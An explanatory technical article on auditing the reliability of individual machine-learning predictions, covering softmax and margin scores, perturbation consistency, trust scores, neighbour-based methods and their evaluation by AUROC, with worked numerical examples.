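# Auditing the reliability of single predictions after a model is trained

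## What it means to trust a single prediction

Pointwise reliability is how far a user can trust one particular prediction of a machine learning model, as opposed to how often the model is right on average. It matters when people act on individual predictions. A doctor treating one patient or a judge deciding one bail request needs to know whether to trust the prediction for that case, and the model's accuracy across the whole population is of little help. Researchers have worked on the problem since at least the early 1990s, under names such as trust scores, classification with a reject option and selective prediction. Most of their methods attach a number to each output of a trained model. The number is a reliability score if higher values should go with predictions more likely to be right. Reversing its sign gives an uncertainty score, for which higher values mean less trust.

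### Average accuracy and the single case

A hypothetical classifier is tested on an audit set of 1,000 labelled cases that its developers kept out of training. It gets 900 right and 100 wrong. A reliability score sorts the same cases into three bands.

| Score band | Cases | Errors | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 12 | 588 | 98% |
| Middle | 300 | 38 | 262 | 87% |
| Low | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

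The 90% accuracy figure describes the 1,000 cases together. It badly overstates the reliability of an answer from the low band, where half the answers are wrong, and understates the reliability of one from the high band. Another classifier could also make 100 errors but at the same rate in every band, with 60 in the high band, 30 in the middle and 10 in the low. Its accuracy would still be 90%, but its score would not help anyone tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize how developers evaluate AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, because accuracy does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

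High average accuracy can also hide a classifier's very poor performance on a subpopulation with few members in the training data, as Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) point out in *Tutorial*, an overview of safe and reliable machine learning. Measuring accuracy for each group helps if someone has thought of the right groups, but each result is still an average over the people in that group.

An audit after training leaves the model's weights and learning algorithm unchanged and uses a separate procedure to judge how far to trust each output. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, distinguish this from methods that build uncertainty estimates into training, which don't help someone who receives a finished model. Saria and Subbaswamy treat the audit as monitoring, in which the system checks each new case as it arrives and rejects the output if it looks unreliable. The true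 answer is usually unknown at that point, so the audit has to rely on indirect evidence.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call a prediction reliable may mean that it is probably correct, that it would have been much the same if the model had been trained on different data, or that the training data included many similar cases. A prediction can have any one of these properties without the others, and much confusion comes from measuring one and reporting it as another.

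Correctness is what the user finally cares about. Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, define reliability as the degree of trust that the predicted class equals the true one. In their example a classifier gives a patient a 0.89 probability of having a tumour. The cut-off is 0.5, so the output is "positive". The audit then adds a number of its own, perhaps 0.7, for how far to trust that "positive". (Weather forecasters use "reliability" for something else again, the agreement between stated and observed frequencies, which this literature calls calibration.)

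Models that perform well on average can still give unstable predictions for individuals. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They used 594 defensible ways of building such a model, varying the algorithm, the handling of measurements and the hospital that supplied the training patients, and applied each to 100 random training samples. Every model then estimated the risk for the same 100 real patients. By the usual standards, the models were good, and about equally so. On average, a patient with cancer got a higher estimated risk than a patient without it in 92 to 93% of pairs. But the estimates for the same patient varied widely. Even with 10,000 training cases per model, the middle 95% of estimates for a patient spanned 0.39 on average,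 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.99 for one patient. When surgery was recommended at a risk of 0.1 or higher, the recommendations of 11% of the models, on average, differed from the majority for a given patient.

Some of the change in a prediction between retrainings may come from the fitting procedure rather than the data. To separate the two, *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) retrains each type of model 100 times on resampled data, and 100 times on unchanged data with only the random seed varied. Any change in the prediction across the second set of runs comes from the fitting procedure alone.

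Stability is sometimes a sign that a prediction is true, but a model that ignores its input and gives everyone the average risk is also almost perfectly stable. Unstable estimates can still support the same decision. For example, a patient's estimates might range from 0.5 to 0.95 and all lead to a referral to the same surgeon.

Closeness to the training data is connected with stability, because a prediction that rests on few similar cases tends to move when those cases change. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, express this for clinicians as the number of hypothetical patients with the same characteristics whose average outcome would be as uncertain as the model's prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome with risk p, the variance of an average over n patients is p(1 − p)/n. If the predicted risk is 20%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points, then 0.16/n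 = 0.0064, and n is 25. The prediction is therefore as uncertain as an average over 25 such patients, even if the training set holds thousands of patients. This figure assumes that the model has the right form, which is a large assumption given what happened to the ovarian tumour estimates when the form varied.

Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, judge closeness without a model by computing a "distrust" value from the data set alone. They give the example of a judge who has a predicted risk of reoffending in a bail case. If the data contain hardly anyone like the defendant, the judge has a reason to set the prediction aside and can state that reason in writing. This is an advantage, but the value can't distinguish a good model from a bad one, because it is the same for every model trained on those data.

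### Density and local fit

Most scores based on similar cases derive from two criteria that Schulam and Saria trace to a 1992 paper by James Leonard, Mark Kramer and Lyle Ungar. Under the density criterion, a prediction is more reliable if the training data contain similar inputs. Under the local fit criterion, it is more reliable if the model made small errors on similar inputs.

Kramer, Leonard and Ungar also patented the method, as *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*, in an application from September 1991. They objected that a neural network gives no signal when it extrapolates, and that global error measures can hide regions where it fits badly. They therefore added outputs to the network. One estimates how densely the training data lie around the new input, and others give a confidence interval based on the errors nearby.

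A small example in the patent shows why it uses both a density estimate and a confidence band. A network learns a curve from noisy points with inputs between −1 and 1. The inputs are the same in two versions of the example, but the noise is constant in one and grows from left to right in the other. The density estimate hardly differs between the versions, since it depends only on the inputs, so an auditor who had only that estimate would trust predictions at the noisy end as much as those at the quiet end. The confidence band widens to the right as the noise grows. Outside the interval, the auditor needs the density estimate to flag unreliable predictions, because the confidence band is based on errors at the nearest points, which may be too far away for small errors there to prove much.

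The result depends on how the auditor defines "similar" and which errors the auditor looks up. *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2024) uses a simple rule. It averages the model's absolute errors on the three training points closest to the new case, and counts the forecast as unreliable if that average is at least twice the 90th percentile of all training errors. However, a flexible model may have nearly memorised those three points, in which case their errors will be small and the rule will rarely flag the forecast. Kramer and colleagues avoided this problem by taking each point's error from a network trained without that point.

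### Noise in the outcome and ignorance in the model

A prediction can be wrong because the outcome is partly random given the model's inputs (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has learned the wrong thing (epistemic uncertainty). For example, under aleatoric uncertainty, two patients may have identical measurements but different outcomes. Even the best possible model will then be wrong about one of them, and more training data will not help.

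Uncertainty about a prediction has several sources, and more data reduces only some of them. Barreñada and colleagues distinguish which cases happen to be in the training sample, the choices made in building the model, and differences between where the data came from and where the model is used. When only the training sample varied, the average spread of a patient's risk estimates fell from 0.22 at 400 training cases to 0.04 at 10,000. When the other sources were included, the spread at 10,000 cases was the 0.39 given above. Ordinary confidence intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling.

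The distinction matters for choosing a score because measures of stability don't detect noise. A hundred models trained on enough tosses of a fair coin will all put the probability of heads very close to one half, but a bet on heads will still lose half the time. Density doesn't detect noise either. Local fit does, because noisy outcomes produce large errors on similar cases, but it doesn't separate noise from the model's own mistakes. The 50 errors in the low band of the table could therefore come from noise or from kinds of cases that the classifier never learned. More training examples might fix the latter, but only a new measurement that carries more information could help with noise.

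Even the noise in an outcome is random only relative to the model's inputs. Adding a blood test to the inputs may make some of that noise predictable. For the same reason, Barreñada and colleagues doubt that a person has a "true" individual risk. Everyone belongs to countless groups, one for each choice of characteristics, and each group has its own risk.

### A ranking, a probability or a guarantee

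Some audits only rank predictions by how much trust they deserve, which is enough for many purposes. For example, someone with time to check 100 of the 1,000 cases by hand should check the low band, which contains half of all the errors.

The usual measure of such an order is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score that carries no information gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. In the table there are 900 correct and 100 wrong predictions, hence 90,000 pairs to compare:

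- A correct prediction from the high band beats every error in the middle and low bands: 588 × 88 = 51,744 pairs.
- A correct prediction from the middle band beats every error in the low band: 262 × 50 = 13,100 pairs.
- Pairs within one band are ties: 588 × 12 + 262 × 38 + 50 × 50 = 19,512, which count for 9,756.

The total is 74,600, and 74,600/90,000 is about 0.83. The treatment of ties matters when a score takes few values. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties and would yield 0.72 on the same table. The 92 to 93% in the ovarian tumour experiment is also an AUROC, but it measures how well the models separate patients with cancer from patients without it, whereas the AUROC of an audit measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

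A stated probability is a stronger claim than a rank. Probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the predictions given 80% confidence are right. Suppose the classifier had stated 99% confidence in the high band, 95% in the middle and 80% in the low. The AUROC would still be 0.83, because the order is the same, but the stated figures would be too high by 1, about 8 and 30 percentage points, an average of 5.9 points weighted by band size. Conversely, a system that gave all 1,000 cases 90% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Calibration and ranking are separate properties, and users need an audit report to give both.

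Calibration does not establish how reliable a single prediction is. The high band's 98% accuracy is consistent with each of its 600 cases having a 2% chance of error, but also with 588 being certain to be right and 12 certain to be wrong.

Finally, a guarantee is a claim about a procedure, made under stated assumptions. For example, a method might output a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the true one at least 95% of the time, provided that future cases come from the same source as past ones. The 2% error rate in the high band was observed on 600 cases and is not a guarantee of this kind. A bound on future errors would have to account for chance in which cases were drawn. Shahbazi and Asudeh object that such guarantees for intervals and sets hold over the data as a whole and may fail in sparse regions, for instance on minority groups. Their objection is sound, but without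 further assumptions, no method can offer a useful guarantee that holds at every input.

### What to settle before computing a score

An auditor has to decide what counts as an error. For a classifier this is usually clear, but a predicted temperature or price is almost never exactly right. Schulam and Saria set a tolerance τ and call a prediction correct if it lies within τ of the true value. A forecast of 21 degrees on a day that reaches 23 is then correct at τ = 3 and wrong at τ = 1. Because a score may be good at spotting large errors but poor at spotting small ones, they computed the AUROC over a wide range of tolerances on eight data sets. On one of them, from a power plant, no score they tried reached an AUROC of 0.56 at any tolerance.

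A reliability model can be trained to detect something other than errors. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) trains one to recognise *unstable* predictions of how security fixes will change a rating. The model's AUROC is 0.89 when the threshold for "unstable" is 1, and about 0.92 to 0.93 when the threshold is 2 or 3. These figures measure how well the model detects instability, not the chance that it will spot a wrong prediction.

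The auditor's access to the model and its training data limits which reliability scores can be used. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can still estimate error if some labelled cases are available. In 1995, *Error Estimation by Series Association for Neural Network Systems* described a supplementary network that learns to predict the main network's error from its inputs and outputs, and tested it on fault diagnosis in nuclear power plants. The density and local fit criteria normally require the training data or a substitute for them. Schulam and Saria's method, resampling uncertainty estimation, estimates how much a prediction would change under different training data. It does this without refitting the model, but it needs the gradients and second derivatives of the training loss. Repeating the ovarian tumour experiment would require full access, including permission to retrain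 the model.

Fitting a score, calibrating it or setting its threshold, and testing it each need separate cases, because each step adapts to chance features of the cases it uses. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* trains its reliability model on one part of the data, sets the acceptance threshold on another, and tests the model on the rest. When errors are rare, this split leaves few of them in each part. Dividing the 1,000 audit cases into three equal parts, for example, leaves only about 33 errors in each.

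Cross-validation is the common way to estimate risks for cases that the risk model wasn't fitted on, and it holds out each case in turn. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts the scores of AI models on tests that nobody has run, uses it for its risk estimates. It divides the known scores into folds, fits the risk model on all folds but one, and predicts the risks in the remaining fold without using that fold's scores.

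Likewise, the 98% in the table of bands is a fair estimate only if the auditor fixed the edges of the bands before looking at the 1,000 answers. If she instead adjusted the lower edge of the high band until only 12 errors remained above it, the 98% would be partly luck, and the next 600 cases in that band would probably contain more than 12 errors.

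## Scores read from the model's own output

The cheapest reliability scores use numbers that a classifier computes anyway on the way to its answer. A neural network classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

These look like probabilities, but nothing forces them to match observed frequencies.

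### Four scores from one set of logits

The maximum softmax probability and the margin are both reliability scores. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an input the logits (5, 2, 0). Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 156.8. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of the softmax probabilities p_k, here 148.4/156.8, or 0.95. The margin is the largest logit minus the second largest, here 5 − 2 = 3.

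Entropy and energy are uncertainty scores, so higher values mean less trust. Entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, measures how widely the probabilities are spread over the classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and at most log 3, about 1.10, for three classes. Energy is −log Σ exp(z_k), which here is −log 156.8. The table adds two other inputs for comparison.

| Score | (5, 2, 0) | (5, 2, 2) | (15, 12, 10) |
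|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Margin | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Entropy | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Energy | −5.05 | −5.09 | −15.05 |

With only two classes, the first three scores always rank predictions in the same order, because each depends only on the margin. With more classes, they can disagree. For example, raising the third logit from 0 to 2 leaves the margin at 3 but lowers the maximum softmax probability. In practice, the difference is often tiny. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured how well each score separated right from wrong answers on 10,000 test images. The AUROC was 0.9230 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.9233 for entropy.

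Unlike the other three scores, energy depends on the overall level of the logits. Adding 10 to every logit lowers the energy by 10 and leaves the other scores unchanged. Whether that level is useful depends on what the auditor wants to detect.

### The softmax baseline

The maximum softmax probability became the standard comparison after Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it on image, text and speech models in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They claimed that it ranks errors well, with an AUROC for errors of 0.97 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 10 and 100 classes). They also warned against reading it as a confidence, because wrong answers on the three datasets had average probabilities of 86%, 80% and 66%, lower than those of right answers but still substantial. Temperature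 scaling, which divides all logits by a constant, can bring these probabilities closer to the observed frequency of correct answers while barely changing their order.

Four years later, *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed replacing the softmax score with energy, mainly to recognise inputs of kinds absent from the training data. The log of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit, so the softmax score loses the overall level of the logits, which energy keeps. In one of the paper's examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. With the threshold set so that 95% of ordinary images passed, the share of foreign images that also passed fell from 51% with softmax to 33% with energy, averaged over six data sets. The average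 AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919.

This advantage depends on the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compares softmax, energy and the largest logit alone on the same task, and their ranking changes from one network architecture to another. Energy can also do much worse than softmax when the task is to spot errors on ordinary inputs rather than to spot foreign inputs.

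All four scores are computed from the same logits, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) argues that they therefore share a blind spot. In one of the paper's networks, the last layer receives 768 numbers describing the image. For any image, there is one direction in which a small change to those numbers alters the maximum softmax probability fastest. Small changes in the 767 directions at right angles to it barely affect the score, even if they matter for whether the answer is right. Any smooth score that reduces 768 numbers to one has the same property, so having 767 such directions is a less serious flaw than it sounds. But a second score can add information only if it responds to something else.

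### Changing the input slightly

An auditor can look for that extra information by making small changes to the input that should not affect the right answer, and checking whether the prediction stays the same. For example, a mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so if the classifier changes its answer to "dog", the original answer looks fragile.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, measured how far a classifier's softmax probabilities moved when they mirrored the image. The classifier was right about 70% of the time. The movement detected its errors with an AUROC of 0.809, against 0.807 for the maximum softmax probability, so running the classifier a second time barely helped. They reached 0.846 by training a small network on the logits from the original image and five changed versions. But this needs labelled examples of the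 classifier's errors, and the network can use the logits for more than measuring disagreement, for instance by averaging them.

The most thorough test so far is an October 2026 preprint by Kalita and Singh (2026), *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* Their Decision Consistency Framework applies six mild changes, one at a time:

- a rotation by 2 degrees
- a 10% increase in brightness
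- a 10% increase in contrast
- faint random noise
- a slight blur
- JPEG compression at quality 75

Label stability is the share of the six changed images on which the classifier keeps its original label. Confidence deviation is the average absolute change in the maximum softmax probability. The consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus confidence deviation. If the classifier keeps its label on five of the six images and the probability changes by 0.10 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.90)/2, or about 0.87.

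Kalita and Singh acknowledge a flaw in the definition. A classifier that switches from 90% "cat" to 90% "dog" has a confidence deviation of zero. They tried three other definitions, but the best one raised the average AUROC only from 0.819 to 0.833 for the first group of models below.

They ran 201 evaluations on four sets of small images, three of everyday scenes and objects and one of retinal scans. In the table, "frozen" networks were pretrained on a large photograph collection, and only a new last layer was trained for the task. The figures are average AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers on images without added corruption.

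| Models | Evaluations | Softmax | Margin | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks (CNNs) | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen mixed architectures | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
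| Ensembles of five last layers | 36 | 0.851 | not given | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The consistency score did worse than softmax in every group. For the frozen CNNs, it trailed softmax by 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073). The energy score reached only 0.784 on the same networks. The consistency score also needs seven runs of the classifier per image, and the measured slowdown was between 8 and 15 times.

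An additional score is most useful to an auditor for finding confident errors, since low softmax probabilities already flag the others. Among predictions with a softmax probability of at least 0.90, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, close to chance, while the margin reached 0.773.

### Why a changed label mostly repeats the margin

Kalita and Singh explain this result with an inequality that holds for any classifier that predicts the class with the largest logit. Let a be the class predicted for the original image, and let Δ_k be the amount by which a change to the image moves the logit of class k. Suppose the label flips from a to some other class b. Then the new logit of b is at least as large as the new logit of a:

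z_b + Δ_b ≥ z_a + Δ_a, and therefore z_a − z_b ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a.

The margin is the gap between a and its closest competitor, so it is no larger than z_a − z_b. The right-hand side is at most |Δ_a| + |Δ_b|. For any two numbers x and y, (x + y)² ≤ 2(x² + y²), because the difference between the two sides is (x − y)². Hence

margin ≤ |Δ_a| + |Δ_b| ≤ √2 · √(Δ_a² + Δ_b²) ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖, the norm of the logit change, is the square root of the sum of all the squared Δ_k. A label can flip only if the margin is at most √2 times this norm.

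In the earlier example, the logits (5, 2, 0) have a margin of 3. A change of norm 2 cannot flip the label, because √2 × 2 is about 2.83, which is less than 3. The most damaging change of that size lowers the first logit by 1.41 and raises the second by 1.41, giving about (3.59, 3.41, 0), so the first class still has the highest logit. A change of norm 2.2 could flip the label, because √2 × 2.2 is about 3.11, but it would not necessarily do so. For example, if the whole change went into raising the first logit, the margin would widen.

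So a flip depends on the margin, which the auditor already has, and on how the logits move. Consistency can add information only if the logits move differently for wrong predictions than for right ones that started with the same logits. The inequality doesn't show whether they do. The low band of the 1,000 audit cases, for example, has 50 right and 50 wrong answers. If the bands came from the margin, a consistency check would be worth running only if it could distinguish some of the wrong answers from the right ones.

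Kalita and Singh ran this kind of test on the 84 evaluations of frozen networks. They sorted the images into ten groups by margin and checked whether the size of the logit change separated right from wrong answers within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515. Label stability reached 0.535, and some of that could come from differences in margin within a group. On clean images, the six changes moved the logits of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, and labels flipped mostly where the margin was small.

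The inequality also gives an auditor a check that needs only one run of the classifier per new image. The auditor first applies the six changes to, say, 1,000 unlabelled images, records √2 times the largest logit change for each, and takes the 951st smallest of these values as a threshold. If a new image comes from the same source, the probability that its margin exceeds the threshold and one of the changes still flips its label is at most 5%. This bound held in all 84 evaluations, and about 23% of images had margins above the threshold. Of those, 98.9% were labelled correctly, compared with 82.6% of the rest, though the bound limits only flips and does not guarantee correct labels.

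The other weakness of consistency checks is that they miss errors that persist when the input is changed. On the retinal scans, one network was right 63% of the time but kept its label on 91% of the changed images. This was partly because class frequencies differed between the training and test images. One disease made up 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images, and the network recognised only 12% of its cases. To reproduce the effect, Kalita and Singh removed 98% of the bird and cat pictures from a CIFAR-10 training set. The resulting classifier recognised birds and cats only 9% of the time, yet it kept its labels for them after 82% of the changes.

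### Where consistency helped

Consistency did add information when something had corrupted the original output. Kalita and Singh tested 14 networks on a version of CIFAR-10 with 19 kinds of corruption. Across all 19, the consistency score was slightly worse than softmax, at 0.828 against 0.835, but on the four kinds of noise it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Noise had made the networks overconfident, and their average confidence was 38 percentage points above their accuracy. A slight blur removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. A score based on the blur alone reached 0.878 under noise, against 0.753 for the margin.

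This gain was hard to use without knowing the corruption in advance. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with confidence. Consistency improved the AUROC by 0.13 when the training data included labelled examples of the same noise, and by 0.067 when it included all the other corruptions, among them the other kinds of noise. When the training data included only other families of corruption, such as blur, and no noise, the gain was 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The consistency score alone needs no such training, but it did worse than the margin on blurred images, so an auditor has to know which problem is present before choosing it over the margin.

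The other exception was adversarial inputs, which are images that an attacker has altered by tiny amounts calculated to make the classifier wrong. When no pixel changed by more than 2/255 of the brightness range, the consistency score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83. Softmax reached only 0.37, and a value below 0.5 means that attacked images tended to get *higher* confidence than clean ones. Similarly, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, had already found that the effect of mirroring an image separated attacked images from correctly classified ones much better than it separated ordinary errors from correctly classified ones.

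An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but the attack then changes the prediction less often. Kalita and Singh built an attack that also tried to keep the new label stable under the six changes. At a limit of 4/255, the detection AUROC fell to 0.09, but only 6% of these attacks changed the prediction, compared with 98% of ordinary ones. They tried only one attack of this type and don't claim that the defence would withstand a better one.

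### Choosing among these scores

For ordinary inputs, an auditor should start with the maximum softmax probability or the margin. The margin is safer when many probabilities are close to 1, because a system that rounds to two decimals reports everything above 0.995 as 1.00. It can be computed without the logits, as the log of the ratio between the two largest unrounded probabilities. Entropy is a reasonable alternative and was marginally the best score on the retinal scans, at 0.782 against 0.778 for maximum softmax probability. Energy requires the logits. It is a candidate for flagging foreign inputs, once tested on the model in question, but a poor first choice for finding errors.

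If a few extra runs per input are feasible, averaging their outputs works better than counting disagreements. Kalita and Singh averaged the softmax probabilities over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image. This raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 on the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 but left it at 0.865 on the thirteen mixed architectures.

Consistency checks make sense when the auditor suspects sensor noise or tampering, preferably using a change to the input that would partly undo the suspected fault, as blurring does for noise. They are also an option when a system returns only a label, without probabilities, because the auditor can still count how often the label stays the same after the input changes. An AUROC of about 0.70 is much better than having no score.

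## Scores from similar training cases and past errors

An auditor with labelled cases can look up which classes the most similar cases belonged to and how often the classifier was wrong on them, neither of which the classifier's output gives. Some scores apply a fixed formula to these neighbouring cases, so they need a sensible measure of distance. Others come from a second model trained to predict the classifier's errors, which requires enough errors to learn from.

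### The trust score

The best-known fixed formula is the trust score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* as an alternative to the classifier's own confidence. It compares the input's distance from training cases of the predicted class with its distance from those of the nearest other class.

The first step removes outliers from each class. For every training case, the auditor finds the smallest radius that contains k cases of the same class. The auditor then discards the fraction α of cases with the largest radii, because these have few close neighbors in their class. Jiang and colleagues set k to 10 and chose α by cross-validation.

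The second step computes the score for a new input from the cases that remain:

trust score = (distance to the nearest case of any other class) / (distance to the nearest case of the predicted class)

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog". The nearest remaining dog is at distance 2 from the photograph, and the nearest remaining case of another class, a cat, is at distance 1. The trust score is 1/2 = 0.5. Any score below 1 is a warning, because it means the photograph is closer to another class than to the predicted one.

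Without the first step, one mislabelled training case could badly distort the score. For example, a correctly classified dog should score 3 if the nearest correctly labelled dog is at distance 1 and the nearest correctly labelled cat is at distance 3. If someone had mislabelled a very similar dog picture, at distance 0.1, as "cat", the score would drop to 0.1. The mislabelled picture is probably far from the real cats, so its radius within the "cat" class is large and the first step is likely to remove it.

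The formula uses the classifier's label but not its probabilities, so an auditor can compute the trust score for a system that returns only labels. But if two classifiers label the same photograph "dog", they get the same trust score even when one is 51% sure and the other is 99% sure.

A ratio also loses the scale of the distances. Distances of 1.1 to the other class and 1 to the predicted class give a score of 1.1, and so do distances of 110 and 100. In the second case, the input is far from everything in the training data, but the score doesn't reflect this.

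One component of Shahbazi and Asudeh's distrust measures addresses this by converting the radius of the neighbourhood of the k nearest cases in the data set into a probability that the data do not represent the input. An input at distance 100 from its neighbours would have a high value on this component, whatever the ratio. A second component gives the probability that the outcome is uncertain, based on how much the neighbours' true values differ. Keeping the two separate also helps the judge in their bail example, who can state whether the data lack similar defendants or contain similar defendants with different outcomes. Shahbazi and Asudeh report that models performed worse on cases with higher distrust across several data sets and tasks, although density checks can also fail on new kinds of input.

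### What the theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues proved a theorem that links the trust score to agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives every input its most probable class. No classifier with the same inputs can have a lower error rate, but even this one is sometimes wrong because outcomes are noisy. As Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem therefore shows when a label is unreasonable rather than when it is incorrect.

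The central assumption involves a tolerance γ between 0 and 1. If the input's distance to the dense region of class i is less than 1 − γ times its distance to the dense region of class j, then class i must be the more probable of the two. With enough training data, and leaving out a correction for estimation error, two conclusions follow with high probability:

- If the trust score is below 1 − γ, the label differs from the Bayes-optimal one.
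- If the trust score is above 1/(1 − γ), the label is the Bayes-optimal one.

With γ = 0.2, a score below 0.8 means disagreement and a score above 1.25 means agreement. Scores in between allow no conclusion. A score below 0.8 means disagreement because another class is closer by more than the tolerance, and by assumption that class is more probable than the predicted one. Beyond this assumption, the proof only has to show that dense regions estimated from a finite sample are accurate enough. An auditor who doesn't know the true probabilities cannot check the assumption for a particular input.

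Where classes overlap, an input can lie inside the dense regions of both. The correction for estimation error is then at least 1, so neither condition can hold. The theorem therefore gives no conclusion about such inputs, even though errors are likely there.

The theorem also requires the cases of each class to lie on a smooth surface, apart from a share of noise smaller than α. The speed of estimation depends on the surface's dimension, d, which may be far smaller than the number of measurements. One term in the error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of training cases. Halving this term takes 2^(2d) times as many cases, or 16 times for d = 2 and about a million times for d = 10.

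### Results, and the choice of distance

Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score on five small standard data sets, each with a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression. They ranked the test cases by score and measured the share of correct answers above each percentile. The trust score consistently did better than the classifier's confidence. It also beat a similar ratio that ignored the predicted label. When they trained a network on handwritten digits, the advantage shrank as training continued and accuracy rose.

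On larger image collections, they found little or no improvement over the classifier's confidence, and they called the result on CIFAR-100 "essentially a negative result". They measured distances in the last layers of each network instead of between raw pixels, and in one version they first reduced a layer of 128 or 512 numbers to 20. The choice of layer made little difference. One likely reason the distances added so little is that these layers also determine the logits, so the distances partly repeat the information in the softmax probabilities.

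The trust score doesn't guarantee an improvement on small tables of data either. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that a score learned from the classifier's probabilities alone beat the trust score on Adult, a census data set used to predict income.

Which training case is nearest can depend on the units of measurement. Suppose a new patient is 60 years old and 1.80 metres tall. One earlier patient was 62 and equally tall, and another was 60 and 1.50 metres tall. The second is nearer if height is in metres (a distance of 0.3, against 2 for the first), but the first is nearer if height is in centimetres (2 against 30). Rescaling every measurement to run from 0 to 1 removes this problem, but it gives an irrelevant measurement as much weight as an important one.

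Distances inside a trained network give more weight to the features the network uses. *Few-Shot Conditional Learning*, which classifies devices for medical test equipment, computes the trust score from the network's last dense layer. Resampling uncertainty estimation also relies on a model-dependent similarity. But if a network ignores an important feature, cases that differ in that feature will look alike. For small data sets in materials science and other fields, *Analysis of machine learning prediction reliability* reports that a purpose-built similarity metric separated accurate from inaccurate predictions better than the average distance to the 1 to 10 nearest neighbours.

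Correia, Paredes and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Methods for Pointwise Reliability*, compared five ways of using neighbours on the same hospital data. A logistic regression, trained on 3,970 patients, predicted whether a patient needed inpatient care and was right 73% of the time. The best method multiplied three numbers, all based on training cases within a fixed distance of the new patient:

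- the number of neighbours divided by 9, capped at 1
- the share of neighbours whose true label matches the prediction
- the share of neighbours to whom the model gives the same label

If a case has six neighbours, five of them have the predicted label, and the model predicts that label for all six, the score is 0.67 × 0.83 × 1, or about 0.56. In the main test, error rates generally fell as this score rose and were close to zero above 0.8. The pattern held over ten random splits of the data.

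A simpler method counted only neighbours of the predicted class. Among outpatients, predictions with its highest and lowest scores had similar error rates, because it also gave high scores in crowded regions where the two classes were mixed. Two clustering methods did worse still, and left most patients outside any cluster, with a score of 0. Correia and colleagues compared the five methods only with each other. Errors also generally became rarer as the logistic regression's own probability rose, so the benchmark doesn't establish that neighbours add anything to that probability.

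### Training a second model to find errors

An auditor can also train a second model to learn the scoring formula. She collects labelled cases, marks each of the first model's predictions as right or wrong, and trains the second model to distinguish right predictions from wrong ones.

A good classifier makes few errors, so a second model has few examples of them to learn from. If half of the 1,000 audit cases go into training the second model, its training data includes about 50 errors, and only about 6 of them come from the high band. Those confident errors are the most valuable to detect and the hardest to learn. Accuracy is a poor guide to the second model's quality, because a model that called every prediction "right" would be 90% accurate without detecting any errors.

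The classifier's training data may provide too few errors. A flexible network may get 99.9% of 50,000 training images right, which leaves 50 errors, and these may differ from the errors it makes on new images. Cross-validation yields more realistic errors on the whole training set, but the auditor must be able to retrain the classifier.

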